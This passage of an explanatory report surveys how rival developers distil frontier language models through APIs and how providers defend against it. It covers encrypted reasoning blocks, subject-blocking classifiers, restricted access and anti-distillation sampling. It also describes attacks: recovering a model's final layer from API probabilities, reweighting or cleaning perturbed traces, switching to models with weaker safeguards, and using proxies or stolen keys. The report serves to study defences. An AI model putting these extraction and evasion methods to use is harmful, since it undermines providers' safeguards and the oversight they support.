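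Suppose a developer wants 800,000 worked solutions, the number DeepSeek used for its small models. Paying experts $50 for each would cost $40 million. Getting them from an API, at 10,000 tokens each and $25 per million tokens, would cost $200,000. Copying would therefore save the developer almost $40 million and a good deal of time. But if an open-weight model could write solutions of the same quality, using the closed API instead would save almost nothing. A provider is therefore most exposed to copying where its model is clearly ahead of every open one.

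### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The sharpest disagreement is over what Chinese developers would have achieved without American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these developers' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic similarly argues that a copier can acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development.

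Large campaigns show that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much it improved their models. Lambert, who has toured China's leading laboratories, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, thinks the benefit is real but not crucial. He expected the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on its next model. He takes the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously and estimates that they total 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, came to 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times that amount quite reasonable.

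His main reason for doubt is that the best models now need a great deal of RL, in which a student has to learn from its own attempts, which an API cannot supply. The Zyphra researcher makes the same argument and adds that distilled data mostly provides a "cold start" before RL, and that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories.

But a cold start can be worth a lot. When DeepSeek trained R1, the model tried each question 16 times, and the algorithm compared the reward for each attempt with the average of the group. If all 16 attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from. A model that solves a question with probability p gets at least one success with probability

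1 − (1 − p)^16

The question is useful 1.6% of the time when the success rate p is 0.1%, and 56% of the time when p is 5%. If a modest amount of distilled text raised p from 0.1% to 5%, the question would be useful about 35 times as often. Distillation can therefore make RL practical even when RL produces most of the improvement.

How much a laboratory needs this help depends on its base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by RL alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so R1-Zero had plenty of correct answers to learn from. A laboratory with a weaker base model can also sample many answers, fine-tune on the correct ones and repeat. The Zyphra researcher says this works, though it uses more computing power.

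Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and Lambert sees API access as a way round the shortage because the provider's hardware generates the training data. If he is right, losing access would hurt the laboratories more than the RL argument implies, because they would have to use their own scarce chips to generate that data.

Some copiers may also lack data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies need distillation far less because they can get data from the group's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies of distillation. Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign against it to Alibaba, which weakens the argument, although a company can distil heavily without depending on distillation.

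SCSP cautions that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied ability. It tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Reading approximate values from a chart, it puts the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies allege distillation campaigns from late 2024 onwards, so the gap was narrowest near the start of that period and then grew. That fits poorly with the idea that distillation drives most Chinese progress, but American developers were speeding up at the same time.

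Each of these sources has a stake in the debate. Anthropic sells the models in question, and the agencies want to protect an American lead. Lambert builds open models, and Zyphra distils from other companies' models.

### DeepSeek's account and the advisory's dates

In DeepSeek's R1 paper, which also appeared in *Nature*, Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that any answers from OpenAI's models came in with those pages unintentionally.

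For R1's cold start, the team collected thousands of prompts and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. They kept the correct, readable answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. According to the paper, the language model was DeepSeek's own V3.

Outsiders cannot verify this from the paper, but one experiment makes the account more plausible. The researchers applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024. OpenAI introduced o1 a month later, so the Qwen model could not have been trained on leaked traces from a model of that kind. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently produce reasoning without a reasoning model as teacher, whatever DeepSeek did with R1.

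The agencies contradict DeepSeek's account, but their dates are inconsistent. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end of September). These four came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1, and the last two also came out after the period the agencies give.

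The agencies may instead have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and released V3.2 that December, late enough for V3.2 to have used any model on the list. But the stated period would still be wrong, and the claim would no longer explain the model that made DeepSeek famous.

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the list clearly predate R1. GPT-4o scored 9.3 on AIME, so R1 can hardly have learned to score 79.8 by imitating it. DeepSeek could have used either model for other skills, and the agencies say the skills it extracted include legal work, question answering and several kinds of writing. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, which would have been the obvious teacher for reasoning.

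The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does omit a lot, since DeepSeek's technical report on V3 excludes earlier research and experiments from it. But API fees would have to be very large to change it much. To double it at $25 per million output tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy 224 billion tokens, or 56 million exchanges of 4,000 tokens each, which is more exchanges than Anthropic has attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba together. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent on developing the abilities that DeepSeek allegedly copied.

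## Choosing what the API returns and to whom

A provider can make copying its model harder by returning less or by selling to fewer people, but honest customers lose something either way. The table starts with what the most open API would reveal, and each later row describes an API that withholds more.

| The provider withholds | A copier loses | A customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Extra detail in every answer | A measure of how sure the model was |
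| The full reasoning trace | The steps behind each answer | A way to check reasoning that they pay for |
| The reasoning summary | An outline from which to rebuild the steps | Any view of the reasoning |
| Answers on whole subjects | The strongest model's skills in those subjects | The same skills, for honest work |
| Access for the general public | Nearly everything, unless an approved customer leaks it | Everything, unless the provider approves them |

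### Token probabilities

Probabilities give a student model more to learn from in each answer and can also expose some of the teacher's parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

They relied on a property of the last step in a language model. The model sums up the text so far in a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token:

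z = W h

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h has only d numbers, so the lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions. If d were 2, the scores for every possible prompt would lie on one plane. Someone who collects more than d full lists can find d by counting these directions, and then work out W up to a change of coordinates. The value of d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

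OpenAI's API returned only a few token probabilities per position, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. An attacker could combine the two features to recover the rest of the probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other defences, that providers stop customers from using the features together. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only one layer of the model, which can't answer questions by itself, so it did little to help anyone distil the model's abilities. It is still a good reason to test API features in combination.

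Honest customers use probabilities to see which of a model's answers are uncertain. A company that sorts invoices automatically, for example, can send a person every invoice whose chosen category has a probability below 0.8. Without probabilities, it can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Customers and copiers alike would need about a hundred requests, at a hundred times the price, to estimate a probability of 0.6 to within about 0.05.

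Anthropic has also removed most of users' control over how its models pick tokens. According to Anthropic, its recent models reject any change to the temperature and never pick the least likely tokens, which together make up about 1% of the probability. The fixed temperature prevents copiers from raising it to get more varied training data, but also prevents customers from lowering it to get more repeatable answers. Anthropic may have made these changes for reasons other than preventing distillation.

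### Summaries and final answers

Anthropic has cut back the visible reasoning in stages. It replaced full traces with summaries, and up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of those summaries were more detailed than the rest. From Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get a summary only if they ask for one.

That last change does little against copying, because anyone can get the summary back by changing one setting. Anthropic says the empty default is mainly meant to make answers start sooner. For its latest models, OpenAI may require customers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an optional summary for each step of reasoning.

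All three companies therefore return more than final answers. There is a case for returning only final answers, since student models can still learn from summaries. But a customer whose coding agent deleted the wrong file would then have no explanation, and some answers, such as proofs, already contain most of what a copier wants.

Hiding the trace also means refusing requests to write it out in the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that several ordinary prompt designs can trigger a refusal, including a scratchpad filled in before the answer and a "reasoning" field in structured output. Developers have to rewrite those prompts, but they can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a list of what the model did.

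Anthropic is testing a narrower option for people watching an agent work. The API hides the reasoning but returns a sentence or two between steps, such as a note that the agent has found the bug and is about to edit a file. These notes give users much of what they need and reveal less to a copier than a summary would.

### How Anthropic keeps reasoning hidden

The customer's own program usually keeps the conversation and sends all of it back with each new request. An agent that stops to run a search needs its earlier reasoning when the results arrive, so the reasoning has to travel with the conversation. Anthropic handles this in four steps:

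1. Claude writes its reasoning and then its answer or a request to use a tool.
2. The API returns this output with a thinking block. The block has a readable part, which holds the summary or nothing, and a signature, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.
3. The customer's program stores the block, which it can't decrypt, and sends it back with the next request.
4. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy and gives the model its earlier reasoning along with the earlier messages.

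Copiers have recovered hidden traces, and providers changed their systems in response. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* describes the three ways the company's newer models now restrict the fourth step.

The server checks that nothing before a thinking block has changed, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. For example, a conversation might have two user messages, each followed by a thinking block and an answer. If the developer adds a third message, both blocks stay valid. If the developer shortens the second message to save space, the second block fails the check but the first stays valid. If the developer changes the system prompt, both fail.

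A failed check normally produces an error. Developers can instead have the API drop the failed blocks, so the model answers without the reasoning they contained. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens.

The server also checks which model a request is for. Stronger models can usually read the reasoning blocks of weaker ones, but not the other way round. On Anthropic's own API, for example, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it switches from Opus 5.5 to the stronger Fable 5.1. If it switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, it loses that reasoning until it switches back. This keeps the reasoning of the strongest models away from models with weaker safeguards.

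On some models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, such as one in the same parent organisation. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without an error. According to Anthropic, this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for copiers to continue from a new account after a ban. The API can also ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

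### Who has to change their software

Coverage depends on the model and on when the customer opened the account:

| Model | Context check, accounts opened from 31 August 2026 | Context check, older accounts | Only the creating account can use blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about Mythos 5.1. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* exempts it from the context check, while the developer guide lists it among the models with preserved thinking.

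Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. That spared established customers, but Anthropic says resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The context check would not cover an older stolen account on four of the models in the table. Anthropic closed this gap in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, by applying the check to everyone.

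Software that only adds to a conversation keeps working, as do Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code. The check causes problems for programs that change what they have already sent. Many agents replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets long, and Anthropic thinks this is the most common reason integrations will need changes. Others insert reminders into earlier turns or change the available tools partway through.

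Anthropic offers replacements for several of these habits, some still in beta. Its servers can summarise old turns while keeping the latest ones word for word, and developers can add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Claude Code can also search a developer's code for edits that would fail the check.

Hiding a model's reasoning conflicts with deleting personal data, and there is no neat solution. If a company deletes a customer's card number from a stored conversation, it also has to delete every later thinking block, because the hidden reasoning may repeat the number. Claude then continues without that reasoning.

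Customers who go through an intermediary can be less certain about enforcement. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one API, warns that enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which cloud provider handles the request. Edits that work today may fail later. OpenRouter passes the error on without removing the blocks, so the developer has to choose to remove them.

These checks protect only the full trace and don't change the summary or the answer. Anthropic claims only that the checks make copying campaigns more difficult.

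### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's system is similar. It can store the reasoning on its own servers, so that the customer sends back only a reference to the previous response. Customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data receive encrypted reasoning, much as they would from Anthropic. OpenAI describes its removal of reasoning in several situations as one of its safeguards against distillation:

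| Change between two requests | Anthropic, on models with the relevant check | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer edits an earlier message | Error, or the API drops the reasoning if the developer prefers | The API drops the reasoning (GPT-6.2 and later) |
| The developer deletes a whole earlier message | Same as for an edit | No effect by itself |
| The conversation moves to a weaker model | The API drops the stronger model's reasoning | The API drops the reasoning |
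| The conversation moves to an unrelated organisation | The API drops the reasoning | The API drops the reasoning |

OpenAI's version is easier for developers. They can shorten a conversation by deleting old messages, and they get a slightly worse answer where Anthropic's customers would get an error. When an API drops reasoning without returning an error, a developer may not realize why quality fell, although both companies list the dropped reasoning in the response.

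Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also checks which end user is behind each request. A company that runs a chatbot can attach an identifier for each of its users, and the API drops reasoning created under a different identifier. If the company sends no identifiers, the check always passes. The check helps when a copier is one customer of an honest business, but not when the copier controls the account.

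Google also encrypts its models' reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that developers must send the encrypted signatures back and that Gemini 3 models check for them more strictly than earlier models. Google says the purpose is to improve performance when the model uses tools, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic openly present their newest checks as measures against distillation.

### Refusing whole subjects

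Fable is Anthropic's strongest line of models on general sale. Automated classifiers check every request to it and block some subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and the developer documentation describe four categories that matter here:

| Blocked on Fable | Examples | Model that can answer instead | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
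| Offensive cybersecurity | Exploits, malware | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Developing frontier language models | Large-scale training systems, AI chip design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Requests to write out the hidden trace | None | Yes |

Anthropic's apps switch to the other model automatically. API customers receive a refusal unless they have set up the switch themselves.

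Honest customers lose a lot in these subjects. Anthropic tells security workers to expect frequent switches and does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so a document can trigger a block even when the question is harmless.

Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in the three categories marked "Yes" since 24 September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic says it wrongly blocks the fewest requests in these categories, and that the charge should disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. The charge is small for short prompts. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost $320. Losing the answers would hinder a well-funded copier far more than paying the charge.

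The block on language-model development targets rivals even when they aren't collecting answers to imitate. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude to build RL environments and study model architectures, which hiding reasoning alone would not prevent. But the block also affects researchers who pose no competitive threat.

Many of them objected when Fable 5 came out, partly because the limits were hidden, so a researcher building an AI system could get a weaker model without being told. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work itself and should let everyone else have access. Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible within days.

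Labelling the switch to a weaker model makes this defence slightly less effective, because copiers can discard answers they might otherwise have trained on by mistake. But honest customers need the label to know which model they are paying for.

### What happened when Zhipu tried Fable

Anthropic has described the best-documented test of this approach. It accuses Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, of trying to copy American models' cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and first tried to get solutions from Fable, but abandoned the attempt because the safeguards spoiled so much of the result.

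They then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and to the top model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic says they chose these models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. They mainly targeted the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

If this account is right, the refusals protected Fable, but Zhipu still had two alternatives, one of which was an older Anthropic model. A provider that blocks a subject on its newest model therefore also has to consider what its older models will answer, and it can't control what its competitors' models will answer. The refusals may still have reduced what Zhipu gained if the other models were worse at hacking than Fable.

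Blocking a subject also may not stop a student model from improving in it. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected answers contain little about either. General reasoning learned from mathematics or programming seems to carry over to those subjects.

### Selling to fewer customers

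Anthropic says it does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for national security reasons. Proxy resellers have made that rule easy to evade. A stricter provider would admit only customers it has approved.

Claude Mythos works this way. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities and price as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity work. The company limited the previous version, Mythos 5.1, to approved customers in Project Glasswing, while anyone can buy Fable 5.1.

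Selling both versions limits what the public loses, because most people get nearly all of the model through Fable and approved organisations can get the abilities that Fable blocks. Requiring approval also stops copiers from using the easiest method, which is to open thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic says it has seen distillation attempts only against models on general sale, and none against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

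That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a copier who mainly wants coding or general reasoning can get both from Fable and has little reason to attack Mythos. Attackers can also steal approved customers' API keys. But because there are fewer approved customers, a provider can monitor each one much more closely than it could monitor millions of public accounts.

Restricted release is the strongest choice in the table because the API is no longer public. Small companies, university groups and students can't use the model unless the provider accepts them, whatever their intentions. The provider also loses revenue from everyone it excludes, which is a large loss for a company that needs sales to pay for its next model.

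A provider gives up less by restricting access only temporarily. Google at first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Whatever Google's reason, a launch of this kind delays anyone who plans to copy the model through ordinary accounts. If a provider admits only selected customers for the first six weeks, a rival that relies on ordinary accounts and needs ten weeks to collect answers and train a student model finishes sixteen weeks after release instead of ten.

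## Altering answers so that they teach less

Hiding the reasoning trace takes it away from customers as well as copiers. A provider could instead alter the trace so that it stays useful to readers but a model trained on it learns less. Changing a model's answers in this way is called output perturbation.

Researchers designed most of these methods for APIs that return the full reasoning trace. Providers that withhold it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could alter only the summary and the answer, which are the parts their customers rely on.

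### Antidistillation sampling

The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It changes how the model picks each token, by favouring tokens that would harm a student trained on them:

p̃ ∝ exp((1/τ) log p + λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's own probability for a token, τ is the temperature, and p̃ is the probability the API uses. The ∝ sign means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Δ estimates how much training on the token would raise a student's error on a chosen task, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at 0, the model picks tokens as usual.

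Take three possible tokens, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.5:

| Token | p | Δ | p × exp(0.5 × Δ) | p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Token A is still the likeliest, but the most harmful token, C, is now twice as likely as before.

The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it estimates Δ with a stand-in student, a small model of its own. Measuring Δ directly would mean training the stand-in for one step on each possible token and comparing its error before and after. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 100,000 training steps for every token the teacher writes.

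Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper way. Before serving any requests, the provider computes g, the direction in which a small change to the stand-in's parameters θ raises its error fastest. It then saves a second copy of the stand-in, moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. For each token,

Δ ≈ (log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)) / ε

where the probabilities are those of the two stand-ins. A token gets a high Δ if the slightly worse copy finds it likelier than the original does, because training on that token pushes a student towards the worse copy. One run of each stand-in gives the Δ of every token in the vocabulary at once.

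The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the stand-in and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The defence worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different families. Raising the temperature also makes traces worse for training, but pushing the student below its pre-distillation score this way reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%, compared with 70% with antidistillation sampling.

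Even so, the defence makes the teacher less accurate too. Libon and colleagues put the trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of student accuracy for a 20% loss of teacher accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A company whose customers pay for accuracy can hardly accept that loss.

Accuracy scores also don't reflect some of the damage. In one published example, the teacher's trace for a problem about a painter's monthly sales included "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" and a claim that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests. The teacher then calculated the correct answer, $1,200, so a test that checks only final answers would count this as a success. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a successor to the method, argues that evaluations must also measure whether the traces are fluent and usable.

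### The distillation game

Savani and colleagues tested their method on a copier who trains on every answer equally, gibberish included. A real copier would probably look at the data first. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe the contest as a game in which the provider moves first and the copier responds:

min over π_rel, max over π_eff, of E[v(x, y)]

The provider chooses π_rel, the altered model that customers use, which must stay within a set distance of the original so that its answers remain useful. The copier then chooses π_eff, the mix of answers the student effectively trains on. This mix must stay within a set distance of what the API returned, because the copier can favour some answers over others but can't invent new ones. The value v(x, y) measures how much the answer y to prompt x helps the student, and E is the average.

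The provider's best strategy is to multiply the probability of each answer by exp(−λv), where v is the answer's value to the copier and a larger λ makes useful answers rarer. The copier's best strategy is the opposite, multiplying the weight of each answer by exp(ηv), where η sets how selective the copier is. With η = 1, a clean trace with a value of 2 gets about 20 times the weight of a garbled trace with a value of −1. Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's best strategy when v is computed from the stand-in model's gradient.

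Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defence, called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's:

p̃ ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_stand-in^γ

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the stand-in gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With γ = 0.5, the API uses probabilities of about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19. The text moves towards what a small model would have written, which leaves a small student less to learn.

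On GSM8K, the results for one setting of each defence were:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, answers weighted equally | Student, useful answers weighted more | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling looks impressive against a simple copier, lowering the student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by only 5. But an adaptive attacker cut the student's loss to 5 points just by reweighting the same answers, without sending new requests.

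By the yardstick in *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a defence that lowers the student's score by only as much as the teacher's is no better than selling a worse model. Antidistillation sampling does no better than that in this test, and it nearly triples the time needed to generate an answer. Product of experts does slightly better, with the student losing about 7 points for the teacher's 6. On MATH, a harder set of problems, both defences cut the student's score from 15% to 9%, and reweighting brought it back to 13%.

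Traces were also easier to read with product of experts than with antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a person could check each step, and product of experts earned more high grades. Claude's grades agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30 traces.

### Cleaning up and asking again

A copier can also use simpler methods than reweighting. Antidistillation sampling often makes the teacher repeat itself, so Libon and colleagues deleted the repeated passages before training the student. This requires no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence. At every setting where the teacher remained at least 70% accurate, this step alone raised the student's score above its level before distillation.

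How the copier cleans the data seems to matter. When Allouah and colleagues threw out whole traces that contained long repetitions or characters from an unexpected script, the student gained less than 3 points against antidistillation sampling. Deleting only the bad passages keeps any useful reasoning around them.

Lowering the teacher's accuracy also gives honest customers more reason to repeat requests, so the provider can't treat repeats as a sign of copying. If a model is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs about 1.4 requests for each correct answer. When Libon and colleagues allowed the copier as many retries as a customer would need, the student regained nearly all of its accuracy at the stronger settings.

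One possible way to make repeated requests less informative is LADS, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes briefly. It makes suspected copying accounts share the same randomness on similar prompts, so asking again from another account would add less new text.

The defence can also accidentally make the teacher much less accurate. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept the defence's strength, λ, the same, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% to 21%. They had to cut λ roughly in half to restore it. A provider would have to retune the defence whenever it changed the stand-in, and probably whenever it updated the main model.

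All these attacks train the student only by imitation. Any drop in the student's performance that survives them may not last, since Javaheri and colleagues found that such defences break easily once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

### Building the defence into the model

Antidistillation sampling has to run the stand-ins for every token. *DOGe*, short for defensive output generation, does this work in advance. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain only the teacher's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. The training has two goals:

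1. Keep the teacher's answers correct.
2. Push its token probabilities away from those of several stand-in students.

The second goal applies only to the reasoning, so the final answer should stay intact. After training, the model generates text at its normal speed. The provider can switch between the ordinary and the defensive layer without changing the rest of the model. A developer could put the defensive layer into an open-weight model before release, although anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

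*DOGe* makes a teacher model's answers less like a small model's, so that the teacher's reasoning is hard to imitate, while product of experts makes them more like a small model's, so that a student has less to gain from them. Both can reduce what a student learns, but *DOGe* is more likely to produce strange text.

Li and colleagues report that the defended teacher kept or even improved its accuracy while the students' performance collapsed. But Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, list a loss of teacher performance among the method's drawbacks, and they saw nonsensical or translated words when they reproduced it. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which the method's trace for a simple word problem contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". Both goals depend on the stand-ins resembling the copier's real model. Li and colleagues did not test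 a copier who reweights or cleans the data.

### Removing the sentences that matter most

Strange text puts off customers and lets copiers see what to clean up. In April 2026, Hartman and colleagues proposed a method called TARS, which is meant to avoid both problems by deleting a few whole sentences and leaving the rest unchanged.

TARS targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. They are often plans, doubts or checks, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", while most ordinary calculations carry out an earlier plan. TARS finds these anchors through the teacher's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text. Some heads repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from those heads. It then deletes up to a chosen number of high-scoring sentences, starting with doubts, plans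 and self-checks.

The teacher has already written its answer by then, so its accuracy doesn't change. The method doesn't need a stand-in student, and it takes only one extra pass of the teacher over each finished trace.

To test whether students pick up these anchors, Hartman and colleagues compared how a teacher and a student ranked the sentences in 128 traces. On MATH problems, the correlation between their rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it. This is only modest support, because the rankings were already similar before the student had seen any of the teacher's traces.

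TARS consistently hindered distillation from two teachers into four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. But a copier could have another model fill in the missing steps, much as Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt traces from summaries. Customers also see a tidier account than the model wrote, which can leave out sentences like "Wait, I made a mistake" that someone checking a doubtful answer would particularly want to see.

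Allouah and colleagues found more extreme deletion in the data released with another defence, which rewrites traces after the model has written them. Its developers reported that a student's GSM8K score fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. But in the released training data, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The defence had mostly removed the reasoning, which a provider could do more cheaply by not returning the traces.

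### Nine simpler defences

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine configurations of four simple defences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts, each defence altered the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on the results. Jiang measured success by dividing the student's score by the score of a student trained on unaltered answers.

| What the API does | Settings | Effect on the student |
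|---|---|---|
| Has another model reword the answer | Light, medium, heavy | No consistent loss |
| Replaces some answers with plausible wrong ones | 5%, 15%, 30% of answers | Conversation score falls from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 at the highest setting; maths and code barely change |
| Cuts answers short | After 512 or 1,024 tokens | No score falls by more than 7% |
| Removes the reasoning | One setting | Maths falls from 67.8% to 31.4%; code is unaffected |

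Rewording fails as a defence because the reworded answer still contains the solution. With the heaviest rewording, the student model scored 69.4% in maths, slightly more than without any defence. Removing the reasoning was the only measure that seriously reduced how much the student learned, and only in maths. In coding, removing the explanation makes little difference because a working program already shows how to solve the problem.

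Most surprisingly, when the API gave wrong answers to 30% of the prompts, the student's coding score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. The difference is about four problems out of 164, so it may well be chance. The harm to customers is much clearer, since they would get wrong answers to nearly a third of their questions.

These results don't rule out simple defences. Jiang deliberately used a student that was already capable, and the success measure doesn't show how much the student gained from distillation. If it had little to learn from the teacher, altering the answers could not have reduced its gains much. A weaker student might lose more. But Jiang tested only a naive copier who trained on everything, and a more careful one would probably do better.

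### Why classifiers are different

Ullah and Khojasteh adapted antidistillation sampling to image classifiers. Their method, ADS-C, alters the probabilities a classifier returns for each image but never changes which label ranks first. It greatly reduced the student's accuracy without reducing the teacher's.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a classifier gives the labels cat, fox and dog probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with Δ equal to 0, 1 and 2. Fox becomes as likely as cat when 0.3 × exp(λ) = 0.6, or λ ≈ 0.693. If the API uses λ = 0.69, the probabilities become roughly 0.376, 0.375 and 0.249. The classifier still answers "cat", but a student that trains on all three numbers learns that the picture is almost as likely to be a fox. ADS-C calculates a separate limit on λ for each image.

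| Image collection | Student's loss with ADS-C | Teacher's loss with ADS-C | Teacher's loss if ordinary antidistillation sampling does the same harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.6 points | 0 | 32.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.4 points | 0 | 27.5 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.3 points | 0 | 22.2 points |

The ordinary method works poorly here because it changes the answers for every image with the same strength. Good classifiers give nearly all the probability to one label for most images. On CIFAR-10, the median probability of the top label was above 0.99999. A mild change therefore has no effect on most answers, while a strong one flips the label on images where the top label had a less decisive lead.

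ADS-C can avoid any loss of accuracy because a classifier returns both a label, which most customers want, and a list of probabilities, which helps a student model learn. The API can distort the probabilities without changing the label. With a language model, the customer wants the same text that a copier trains on, so any defence that changes the text for the copier also changes it for the customer. If an API always picks the most likely token, a rule that never changes the most likely token would leave the text unchanged, and a student model would learn as much from it as before.

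"No loss" also refers only to the label. The company in the previous section that sends doubtful invoices to a person relies on the probabilities, and ADS-C would make many confident answers look doubtful. A copier who knows about the defence can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which are as accurate as before. On CIFAR-10, a student trained that way scored 29.7 points higher than one trained on the altered probabilities. ADS-C protects the model from such a copier no better than returning only labels would.

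### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

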